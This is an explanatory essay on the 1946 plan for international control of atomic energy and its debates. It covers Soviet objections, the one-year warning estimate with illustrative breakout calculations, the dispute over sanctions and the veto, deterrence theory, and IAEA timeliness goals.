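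The second report partly answered the charge of arbitrary rule. It described the agency's ownership as a trust held for all the member states jointly, and the treaty would have closely limited what the agency could do with its property. Siting rules fixed by treaty would also have made it harder for the agency to favour anyone. But the agency would still have run the reactors, so any decision to shut one down would have affected a host country that depended on its electricity.

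Soviet delegates also complained that the agency could hold back a country's economic development, and the siting rules could indeed have done so. A country that already hosted its full quota could not have had another dangerous plant, however much it needed the power. The board had openly accepted this drawback when it put security before economics. It would have most harmed countries planning rapid industrial growth, including the Soviet Union.

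Another objection was that international staff and inspectors would learn where Soviet heavy industry and arms factories were. The Soviet delegates assumed that American commanders would soon know too. The United States had much less of this kind of information to hide, so a distribution of plants that looked equal on a map could have harmed the Soviet Union more.

The drafting did not change the Soviet position. Seven countries adopted the detailed proposals in committee on 27 August 1947, and two days later Gromyko rejected them as an extension of the American programme and a threat to sovereignty, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947). The full Commission adopted its second report in September, with the Soviet Union voting against it and Poland abstaining, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy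 News* (1947).

Soviet motives were probably mixed, and the Soviet objections could have been both sincere and convenient. The Soviet Union was working hard on its own bomb during the talks. A government that expected to have its own plants within a few years had little to gain from hosting somebody else's, especially if those might arrive later.

The Soviet alternative was to let countries keep and run their own plants, with periodic inspections and with quotas for sharing out raw materials and fuel. The quotas could have limited how much material each country received, but inspectors would again have had to find out what a lawful plant was really doing. A scientific adviser from the time of the talks wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet proposal of 1947 was very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, most countries have promised not to make nuclear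 weapons and accept inspection of their own plants. They build those plants wherever they like, and no quota keeps one country's capacity in line with another's.

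## Where did the estimate of a year's warning come from?

The estimate comes from one sentence of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report says that even if a government seized the plants, "a year or more would be required after seizure" before it could make enough atomic weapons to have "an important influence on the outcome of war". It gives no separate estimate for the first bomb, which would have come sooner.

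The report also gave no calculation, number of bombs or rate of production to support the estimate of a year. Barnard and colleagues may well have had such figures, since they wrote that they had had unlimited access to the facts and had left some out for security reasons. American bomb production was a closely guarded secret in March 1946. The published text doesn't show whether the year was an engineering estimate or a round number that the five men could agree on.

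### The conditions attached to the year

The estimate assumed that the Authority had taken all its precautions: small stocks, denatured or dilute where possible, and plants that were hard to convert to bomb-making and spread across several countries. The board wanted to prevent any build-up of material "quickly convertible into important quantities of explosives", but it never said how small the stocks had to be, even though the estimate of a year depended on their size.

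Two other figures published with the plan are easy to confuse with the year's warning. One is the two or three years that Barnard and colleagues allowed for making a small number of weapons from the fuel of a licensed power reactor. Making fewer weapons would take longer this way because a government diverting the fuel would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. A government that seized the Authority's plants would already have much of the equipment.

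The other is the year that a rival on a five-year programme might save through American disclosures during the negotiations. Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could move that fast, and it expected the disclosures to be of little help to a much slower programme.

### A rough calculation

A figure like "a year" depends on how long a government needs to start making bombs, how fast it can make them, and how many it wants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government seizes the plants on its territory, needs 3 months to restart them and set up a weapons workshop, and then makes 5 bombs a month. If it wants 50 bombs, it needs 13 months in total.

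> breakout time = preparation time + (bombs wanted − bombs' worth of usable stock) ÷ bombs made per month

If the government seizes no usable stock, it needs 3 + 50 ÷ 5 = 13 months. A usable stock worth 20 bombs cuts this to 9 months. With a stock worth 50 bombs, it needs only 3 months, because it only has to turn the material into weapons.

The inputs are invented, so the 13 months are not evidence for the board's figure, but the example does show that the stock matters most. Suppose all the Authority's plants together can produce material for 5 bombs a month, and five hosts have equal shares. Each host can then make 1 bomb a month and needs 53 months, rather than 13, to reach 50. But spreading the plants doesn't slow down a host that seizes a usable stock worth 50 bombs. It still needs only 3 months, because it has no more material to produce.

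### What the American plants produced

Five bombs a month is somewhat more than the United States expected to make in the autumn of 1945. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *The Third Shot and Beyond* (2012) reproduces the transcript of a telephone call on 13 August 1945 between General John Hull, who worked on plans for the Pacific war, and Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves. Seeman expected three or possibly four bombs in September and probably three in October.

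After the Japanese surrender, production was far lower. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons built in 1945, 7 in 1946 and 4 in 1947. It also gives a total stockpile of 2 for 1945, so it evidently leaves out the bombs dropped on Japan. The stockpile was 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals of 6, 11 and 32 for 1945 to 1947, and 110 for 1948. The two series may differ in what they count as a weapon. On either count, the United States, the only country with working plants, took more than two years after the war to reach 50 bombs.

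The next table puts these rates into the formula, again with 3 months of preparation, no usable stock and a target of 50 bombs.

| Rate of production | Bombs per month | Months to 50 bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected for October 1945 | 3 | 20 |
| Built in 1946–47, official count | 0.46 | 112 |
| Added in 1946–47, higher count | 1.08 | 49 |
| Built in 1948, official count | 3.6 | 17 |
| Built in 1949, official count | 10.3 | 8 |

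The rates for 1946–47 are a poor guide to what a government in a hurry could have done, because work at Hanford slowed after the surrender and did not expand again until the second half of 1947. The rate for 1949 is too high for a single host, because it is the output of the whole American complex after several years of practice. A host with a fifth of that capacity would have needed about 27 months.

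"A year or more" therefore looks reasonable, and even cautious, for a government that seized plants like those of 1945 but no usable material. By 1949, a country that seized a complex as productive as the American one could have made a bomb in less than a year.

The 3 months of preparation are harder to check. The Nuclear Museum dates the first discharge of irradiated uranium from Hanford's B Reactor to 25 December 1944 and the arrival of the first plutonium at Los Alamos to 2 February 1945, 39 days later. Three months would therefore leave some time for weapons work if the seized reactor already held irradiated fuel and the extraction plant worked. That would probably be too little time for a government that had to load fresh fuel or still lacked a bomb design.

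### What the scientists said about denaturing

Denatured stock counts as zero in the formula until somebody removes the denaturant. As soon as the plan was published, people publicly asked how long that would take, and Groves gathered Manhattan Project scientists to answer. The Department of State (1946) released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after the plan. The twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the board's five members; Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos; and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

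The statement explained that a denaturant is an isotope of the explosive material, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Removing the denaturant takes a separation plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

The scientists thought that building such plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. But if the plants already existed and were ready to run, production could become significant after "some months". They considered it "unwise to rely on denaturing" to provide an interval of as much as a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

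The scientists did not discuss seizure, but their warning creates a problem for the board's estimate. Under the plan, host countries would have had similar plants, including plants for enriching uranium. A government that seized an enrichment plant and a stock of denatured uranium would have had roughly the equipment it needed to make the uranium explosive again. Suppose "some months" means 6 and making the weapons takes another 3. If the denatured stock is enough for 50 bombs, the government would have them in 9 months.

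If the Authority had stored denatured uranium only in countries without an enrichment plant, some hosts would have had the plants and others the stocks, and one country could no longer have easily matched a seizure in another.

The scientists added that some denatured material could still explode, though far less effectively. They still thought denaturing would most probably be helpful within the plan, and pointed out that the board had never proposed to rely on it alone.

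### How many bombs would have influenced a war?

The board named no number, but in September 1945 planners in the Army Air Forces had tried to calculate how many bombs the United States should have ready on the first day of a war with the Soviet Union. They listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and gave 15 of them first priority. Most of these would need three bombs each, and the 15 together would need 39. The planners added 10 bombs for enemy bases within range of the United States and 10 for cutting off the battlefield, for instance at the Suez Canal, for a total of 59.

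They expected only 48 per cent of the bombs to be effective, allowing for aircraft losses and poor aim, so they divided 59 by 0.48 and got a minimum of 123. The United States would have needed 466 bombs to destroy all 66 cities.

Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that these numbers were excessive. He thought the planners should have assumed at least twice as much destruction per bomb, and he noted that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city although the bomb had not destroyed all of it. He offered no alternative number. Groves later sat on Acheson's committee, but nothing in the published plan shows that the board used his view or the planners'.

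Under the formula, a government starting without usable stock would have 45 bombs one year after the seizure if it made 5 a month, and 27 if it made 3 a month, the rate expected for October 1945. If the board reasoned this way, it may have had a few dozen bombs in mind. The planners' minimum of 123 would have taken about 28 months even at the faster rate.

### The War Department's reading of the year

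The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* used the same figure about a year later. The paper appeared in the Army-Navy Journal on 12 April 1947, and the Air Materiel Command at Wright Field in Ohio reissued it. Its author is unknown, and its subtitle describes it as an expression of War Department "thinking", which is weaker than official policy.

The War Department estimated that a violator would need one year after an illegal seizure to make a significant number of bombs. By "significant" it meant enough to provide an important military capability, which is close to the board's threshold. But the board had treated a year as the minimum ("a year or more"), while the War Department thought that about one year was "the most we can expect" from international control. The War Department showed no calculation either and may have taken the figure from the board,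 so its paper is not much of an independent check.

The War Department expected that, once an agreement was reached, the United States would need about five years to dispose of its own bombs. After that, no country would have a significant number of bombs, but any country with suitable plants could build up a significant number in about a year by openly breaking the agreement. The department argued that the least favourable possibility should determine the minimum level of defence, so the United States had to be ready for atomic war at a year's notice. It concluded that the country should keep its knowledge and its industrial capacity to make bombs indefinitely, in accordance with international agreements.

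This precaution is understandable, but if every host country took it, the preparation time in the formula would fall for all of them. A country that kept designs, trained people and workshops ready to answer a seizure quickly could also make bombs more quickly after a seizure of its own.

The War Department also saw a gap in the board's estimate of a year's warning, which applied only to bombs. An attacker might instead spread radioactive material without any explosion, and power plants would produce such material as a by-product. This could happen with little or no warning.

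A shorter section on the navy's views, based on interviews with senior officers, followed in the same publication. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whose *Navy Department Thinking on the Atomic Bomb* came out in July 1947, may have compiled it. The officers thought that a plan like Baruch's might lead to a war in which atomic bombs appeared only well after the fighting had begun. Other countries would then be fighting a conventional war during their year of warning, with fewer resources for an atomic programme.

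### When a few bombs are enough

American planners had reasons to think in terms of dozens of atomic bombs. The War Department estimated that one bomb released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, but that 800 to 900 tons of smaller bombs, efficiently spread out, would do the same blast damage. So 50 atomic bombs would do as much blast damage as 40,000 to 45,000 tons of ordinary bombs, a small fraction of what the Allies had dropped on Germany. The War Department also considered it unproven that atomic bombs alone could decide a war.

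A government needs far fewer bombs to frighten a neighbour or make others hesitate to intervene. The Air Forces planners thought that three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos. The next table uses the invented example again, with 3 months of preparation and 5 bombs a month.

| Bombs wanted | Months with no usable stock | Months with stock worth 20 bombs | Months with stock worth 50 bombs |
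| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| 123 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 17.6 |

For three bombs, the estimate falls from a year to less than four months, nearly all of it for preparation. A government that had secretly designed its bomb and seized usable material might need only weeks, since it would not have to wait for the plants. The main remaining step would be converting the material for use in a bomb, and the IAEA later estimated how long that takes.

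The first few bombs also matter when the government is aiming for 50. In the case where reaching 50 takes 13 months, it has 5 bombs after 4 months. For the other 9 months, governments considering a military response would face a country that could already destroy a city. Some might still act, especially if they had seized their own plants promptly and had bombs too. But a countermeasure that was fairly safe in the second month could be very dangerous in the sixth, even though the country would still be more than half a year from having the arsenal the board had in mind.

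## Would other countries have acted on the warning?

The board left the response to the governments concerned. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says a seizure would leave other nations in a position "either alone or in concert to take counter ...". It named no penalties and did not require any government to act. Three months later Baruch tried to remedy this by proposing a list of punishable violations and a rule that no great power could veto the punishment. His proposal became a major obstacle in the negotiations, and Americans disagreed about whether it would have made a response more likely.

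### What the consultants expected

The board deliberately avoided the subject of sanctions, the penalties for breaking the agreement. According to Wu, Conant told the consultants at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One of the five later said it would have been presumptuous for technical consultants to make recommendations on something so political.

The group drafting the plan privately expected a violation to end in war. One member imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant. The ruler's scientists would need about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile the other member countries, after getting no satisfactory answer about what had happened to their inspectors, would go to war with conventional weapons, and their planes would attack the atomic plant first.

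This works well enough against Ruritania, a small country without allies, but American officials were actually worried about the Soviet Union. A conventional war against the Soviet Union would have been a third world war, and governments might have been much slower to start one over a seized reactor.

Oppenheimer was more hopeful when he discussed the plan with members of the American delegation at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. One of them, John Hancock, wrote afterwards in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer seemed to put great faith in Americans acting quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock doubted it. He wrote that everyone had known quite well that Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but "the rest of us did not prepare". He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even with official confirmation. He also thought that attacking a country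 with atomic bombs for breaking an agreement would put a heavy strain on Americans' moral fibre, and he called this "the crux of the issue".

German and Japanese rearmament took years, so there was no single day on which other governments had to decide. A seizure would have put more pressure on them to decide. But if Hancock was right that everyone knew, a lack of information was not the main problem in the 1930s, and a clearer signal might not have changed much.

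### Baruch's list and the veto

In his opening speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed that the agreement should fix penalties for five violations:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
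5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

The last three cover the board's danger signals, but some are harder to establish than others. Troops at a plant are easy to see. Interference would count only if it was wilful, so somebody would have to decide whether a customs office had held up spare parts on purpose. Running a project in breach of its licence raises the same difficulty as any rule that depends on purpose.

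Such doubts matter more when a finding leads straight to punishment. Governments that treated a finding as a warning could investigate further. If they instead punished automatically, and inspectors wrongly reported 2 per cent of honest countries, as in the earlier example, nearly four in ten punished countries would be innocent.

Baruch wanted the penalties to be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible, but he did not specify them. He also suggested that individuals could face punishment under the principles the Allies had applied to German leaders at Nuremberg.

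Baruch was much more definite about the veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. He wanted to remove the veto only for violations of the atomic agreement.

Baruch's main argument was about time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The board had allowed "a year or more" for making enough bombs to influence a war, so Baruch was allowing about the same time for just one. He did add, in the text of his speech, that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

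In private he was even more pessimistic. He put the warning at "3 months to a year" and thought new technology could shorten it, according to Wu, who draws here on *The New World*, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the American atomic programme. Wu could not establish where the estimate came from. It is no better documented than the board's estimate of one year, although three months would be plausible for a government that seized usable material.

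### Would a vote have added anything?

When they met Baruch's team, the groups around Acheson and Lilienthal unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable in the politics of the time. Baruch's people answered that without penalties the plan was merely a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable anyway. Baruch then got President Truman's approval for both the penalties and the rule on the veto.

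Baruch had a reasonable case. If a treaty sets no consequence for a seizure, a government planning one can hope that the others will protest and then get used to it. Admiral Leahy, the President's chief of staff, wrote to Baruch that only fear of punishment would make people want to comply. He wanted a Council majority to have the power to impose "automatic and certain punishment".

Leahy, however, was thinking chiefly of atomic retaliation against a country that had already used atomic bombs. That might have deterred an attack, but it would have made no use of the year's warning, and it required somebody to keep bombs. Other commanders Baruch consulted were divided. According to Wu, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz were doubtful about sanctions, while General Spaatz was in favour.

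Acheson argued against relying on other countries to act when he spoke with John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, on 2 November 1946. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him as saying that no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law on countries and that no sanction was automatic. A state can punish opium smugglers because they are individuals, but only other states can act against a state that breaks an agreement.

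Acheson expected that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs. The Soviet Union would dominate Eastern Europe, India and probably China, and the United States would dominate Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America. There would be war, with a rough balance of power, just as there might be without a treaty. He therefore considered the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and thought what counted was whether governments would act. He still thought the treaty obviously needed an enforcement system, but he didn't want to rely on it too heavily.

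Others in the State Department wanted to put off discussing enforcement. Doyle (1946), an assistant to the department's counselor, told Acheson that the talks should first explore what an international authority would do, and that it seemed unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

Acheson was probably right about a great-power war. A Council vote would not have given the United States more divisions or made the Soviet Union weaker. A government that was ready to fight or to take over its own plants could have done so without a vote, and one that was determined to stay out would have found a way to do so even after one. A vote could therefore have changed the behaviour only of governments that would act if they had authority but not otherwise.

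Quite a few countries may have wanted legal cover before acting, especially for measures short of war. A trade embargo works only if many countries join it, and some would have wanted that cover before breaking their contracts. Bombing the reactor in the third month, as in the story about Ruritania, would also have been hard to justify under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a government that seizes a reactor on its own soil has not attacked anyone.

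The American delegation noticed this and, in a memorandum Wu describes, suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" more broadly, to include certain preliminary steps towards an atomic attack. Countries could then have responded lawfully to a seizure without a vote, and so without a quarrel about the veto. Acheson did not think the idea very important, but it fits the board's phrase "alone or in concert" better than Baruch's proposal does. However, a government looking for an excuse to attack a neighbour could have falsely claimed that the neighbour had taken such a step.

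### Why the Soviet Union would not give up the veto

In July 1946 Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept any proposal that would undermine "in any degree" the unanimity of the permanent members on peace and security. The Soviet delegates were already objecting to international ownership, and the veto gave them a second reason to refuse.

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about losing its veto. Wu notes that it knew it had little voting support in the United Nations. Without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have found it guilty of a violation and voted for penalties, including war. The United States answered that countries would freely accept this limit on the veto when they joined, and that the veto would remain for everything else. That answered the legal objection but did not address the Soviet fear of being outvoted.

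The United States had itself insisted on a veto when the Charter was negotiated, because it would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent, and it had not entirely changed its mind. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) describe a discussion on 22 August between Baruch's delegation and American officers about when the United States should give up its bombs. General George Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' military chiefs, check whether the agreed conditions had been met. According to the notes, one merit of this was that it would retain the veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a close associate of Baruch, thought it a very good suggestion, at least for certain types of conditions. It was only a suggestion in a private meeting, but it would have let the United States block a finding that it was time to disarm,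 while the Soviet Union would have had no veto over its own punishment.

In 1947 the Soviet Union offered a small concession, an amendment that would have let the control body decide matters of control and inspection by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The amendment left the veto over punishment in place, but it might have prevented a single government from delaying an inspection, and so have shortened the detection delay. Wu suggests that Baruch missed an opportunity to ask what the appropriate cases were, but Baruch had left his post on 4 January 1947, so his successors probably missed it.

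By the time Truman replied to Baruch's letter of resignation, the UN Atomic Energy Commission had accepted the American proposal by ten votes to nothing, with two abstentions. Truman called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The majority wasn't enough, because the plan needed Soviet participation. In June 1948 the Security Council voted nine to two for an American resolution on atomic control, but the Soviet vote against it counted as a veto, as the State Department (1948) noted.

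Dropping the rule on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that Baruch's position let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because the argument was then about the veto rather than the controls.

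### Iklé and the violator's calculation

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé described the problem in general terms in "After Detection—What?", an article in Foreign Affairs. He complained that the disarmament debate concentrated on how to detect violations, and replied that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, 2009). He argued that only the political and military consequences after detection determine whether the violator stands to gain.

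In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) distinguished four kinds of consequence for breaking an agreement. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically. It may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or it may go further and leave the violator worse off than without one.

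Under the 1946 plan, if one host country seized the plants on its territory and the other hosts took over theirs, the response would only restore the situation. The violator would lose the benefits of the agreement but suffer no other penalty, whereas Baruch wanted the violator to be penalized further.

A simple formula, which is not Iklé's, shows why this matters. Suppose a violator gains *G* if nobody stops it and loses *L* if others find out and respond. Cheating has a positive expected value unless the chance of detection and response together is at least:

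> *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Let the gain be 10 in some arbitrary unit, and let the losses be invented as well:

| Response | Loss to the violator | Chance of detection and response needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others arm to the same level | 2.5 | 80% |
| Others also impose a long trade embargo | 10 | 50% |
| Others go to war and destroy the plants | 30 | 25% |

If matching is the only response, a violator must be fairly sure it will happen to be deterred. A severe penalty can deter even when it is unlikely, which supports Baruch. But severe penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, so as a penalty becomes more severe, the chance that they will impose it may fall faster than the violator's loss rises. The advantage of the board's arrangement was that matching put a relatively small burden on each host and served its own interest.

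Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden plant. If they find it, other governments have a 50 per cent chance of accepting the evidence and, if they accept it, a 40 per cent chance of acting. The chance of a response is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. An open seizure is a much clearer signal, so the first two figures rise to about 100 per cent and the chance of a response rises to about 40 per cent, more than three times as high. Whether this deters a violator depends on how willing other governments are to act and how much their response would hurt.

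Iklé also argued that democracies may explain a violation away. A government that has told its voters that the treaty made them safe will be reluctant to announce that the treaty has failed. Rearming costs money that voters may prefer to spend on other things, and some voters will say that a harsh reaction would destroy what is left of the agreement.

An unmistakable signal removes only one excuse for inaction, that nobody can be sure what happened. Suppose a country seizes a reactor during a hard winter, says it needs the electricity, and promises to return the plant in spring. It lets two of the Authority's engineers stay. Everybody agrees that this is a seizure under the treaty. Foreign ministers who don't want a crisis can still say that the country is short of coal and that patience will get the plant back. If they wait until spring, three or four months of the year's warning will have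 passed.

The activity-based rule helps here, because nobody has to prove that the reactor is for bombs before demanding its return. A public reluctant to pay for rearmament may also be angrier about soldiers driving out engineers than about a gap in the accounts. Nobody knows how much difference this would have made in 1946.

A country could more easily explain away a hidden plant. According to the State Department notes of the August meeting, Groves thought some of the bigger American factories could easily conceal any one of the methods used at Oak Ridge. The board had thought a whole programme would be impossible to hide. If Groves was right about individual plants, the first evidence might have come from a defector or an intercepted message, which a government might not have wanted to publish. The accused country could then have denied the charge for months.

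### Answering a violator without bombs

Baruch asked the officers at that meeting how anyone would deal with a violator if no atomic bombs existed. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council's forces. Eberstadt thought other countries would not accept this. He saw two alternatives, either a common pool of bombs physically held by a United Nations force or no bombs at all. He thought having none fitted the aims of the United Nations better.

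General Lyman Lemnitzer thought it might be much easier to get agreement on a treaty that left nobody with bombs. But he warned that having no bombs in international hands would "put a premium on a nation's getting atomic bombs and using them". The first country to cheat would have the only bombs in the world. Another participant, named Gordon, said that as long as bombs existed, the warning period would be very short, because an attacker would not have to make any. If all of them were destroyed, other countries would have considerably more warning.

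A ready stock of bombs makes the response faster, as Admiral Turner noted, but it also creates something worth seizing. General Cabell suggested, as a compromise, distributing the components among several powers so that no one country could assemble a bomb. The others objected that a veto could prevent the Council from calling the parts in, and that the delay would defeat the purpose of having bombs available.

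Without atomic bombs, the only atomic deterrent is the ability to make them. In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, argued that disarmed countries keep the knowledge and industry to make weapons again. If each can rearm about as fast as the others, cheating may bring no lasting advantage, and this can deter it. But the ability to rearm can also start a race. If a small lead is decisive, a government that merely suspects its rival of rearming has to start at once, and the rival knows this. Schelling therefore wanted disarmament designed so that a country that fell behind would not be in great danger and could respond without haste.

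He was gloomier in "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009). He expected the former nuclear powers to keep plans for rebuilding their weapons at short notice and to prepare attacks on each other's nuclear plants. In a crisis, whoever got the first few bombs could threaten the others or destroy their plants, so every serious crisis would risk becoming nuclear.

The journalist Jonathan Schell had made the contrary case in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that countries abolish their nuclear weapons but openly keep the capacity to rebuild them. A government tempted to break the agreement would then know that its victims could also rearm and retaliate, so deterrence would survive without any finished weapons. Schell also wanted countries to have defences against nuclear attack, since a defence that could not stop thousands of missiles might cope with the small force a cheater could assemble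 in secret.

Schell's argument is close to the board's, since the countries hosting the Authority's plants would each have had the means to rearm and known that the others did too. But Schell wanted the capacity to rearm as a deterrent, whereas the board wanted to keep every host as far from a bomb as it could. Schell and Schelling both think that the ability to rearm can deter, and they disagree mainly over whether a country could exploit its lead before the others caught up.

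### What two months can do

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each start producing bombs 12 months after deciding to arm, and then make 3 a month. A starts first and B starts two months later. A's head start is the time B takes to detect A's move plus the time B then takes to decide to arm. B would detect an open seizure almost immediately, so nearly all of the two months would come from B's hesitation.

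A starts producing bombs in month 12 and B in month 14. When B starts, A has 6 bombs and B has none. A year later A has 42 and B has 36, and the original lead hardly matters. The danger lies in the two months when only A has bombs.

If A's early bombs can destroy B's plants, B may never produce one. Assume that it takes one effective bomb to destroy a plant, and that 48 per cent of bombs are effective, as the American planners of 1945 expected. Then, on average:

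> head start needed = plants to destroy ÷ (0.48 × 3 bombs a month)

| Plants A must destroy | Head start needed | Are two months enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 months | Yes |
| 4 | 2.8 months | No |
| 8 | 5.6 months | No |

If B has only two plants, A can expect to destroy both before month 14. B knows this from the beginning, so it cannot safely wait for clear evidence. It has to start arming at the first rumour, and A, expecting this, has to start even earlier. Schelling feared this race, which could begin even if neither country wanted bombs at first.

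With four plants, B will probably still have at least one working after A has used its 6 bombs, and B can soon begin to retaliate. A therefore gains much less by moving first, and B can take a few weeks to check the evidence. Burying the plants, or building more and smaller ones, would have the same effect. An air defence that stopped half of A's bombers would too, because A would then need twice the head start.

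Even then, A could use the two months to threaten B's cities and demand that B stop its programme. Schell's argument is fairly strong here, because A would have to carry out the threat knowing that B's surviving plants would soon produce bombs. But B's government would have to hold out for weeks with no way to retaliate, and some governments would give in.

Other countries could also respond with ordinary bombers. In the story about Ruritania, they destroy the seized plant from the air long before it produces a bomb. If B finds out at month 2, it has ten months to do the same to A. Vulnerable plants therefore make it easier to stop a violator, but A could also bomb B's plants on the day it seizes the plants in its own territory. If the plants could survive an attack, B could match A more safely, but any country would find it harder to stop a violator.

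With only two countries, the 1946 plan would have been closer to the first row of the table than to the second. The United States made its bomb material in 1945 at two sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and a host with a fifth of the Authority's capacity might well have had no more than two. Spreading the plants over five hosts would have helped a great deal, because a violator would have faced four rivals with perhaps two plants each, or eight in all, and would have needed a head start of nearly six months over all of them.

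But that assumes the four rivals respond promptly. If they all spend six months arguing about what the seizure means, A will have made 18 bombs before any of them has one. On average between 8 and 9 of those will be effective, enough to destroy all eight plants.

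## How much warning do the IAEA's timeliness goals aim for?

Governments never handed their plants to an Authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets countries without nuclear weapons run their own plants, including those that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing plants). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects them. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing. For the material easiest to make into a bomb, the goal is one month, which is longer than the IAEA estimates it takes to turn that material into bomb parts.

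### Lawful plants under inspection

The treaty is close to the arrangement that the board rejected in 1946. Countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing plants have to find out whether anyone is diverting material, that is, removing it from peaceful use to make weapons or for an unknown purpose.

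The board had called a national uranium mine a red light in itself. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the standard safeguards agreement doesn't cover mining or ore processing. Full safeguards procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access and requires them to report their uranium mines, but the mines are still lawful. A government may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

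Part of the activity-based rule survives in the duty to declare. A government has to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and failing to declare it breaks the agreement whatever the plant is for. But most of the material usable in a bomb is in declared plants, and the IAEA designed its timeliness goals for those.

### Quantities, conversion times and goals

The IAEA counts material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a government might be able to make one explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into finished metal parts for the device.

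| Form of material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds and mixtures | Same amounts | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
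| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Irradiated fuel has been in a reactor and is highly radioactive, so a government has to reprocess it behind heavy shielding before using the plutonium in it.

The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The 2022 edition gives the same quantities and conversion times and still relates inspection frequency to the goals, but its section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the goals.

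The conversion times assume that a government already has every workshop it needs, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. They leave out transport and final assembly. In the formula used earlier for the 1946 estimate, these assumptions correspond to a preparation time of almost zero and a target of one bomb.

The physicist Thomas Cochran checked the shortest of these times against the Hiroshima bomb in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). By his account, Oak Ridge had probably not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. The metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less. Seven to ten days seems a fair estimate of the time a government would need today.

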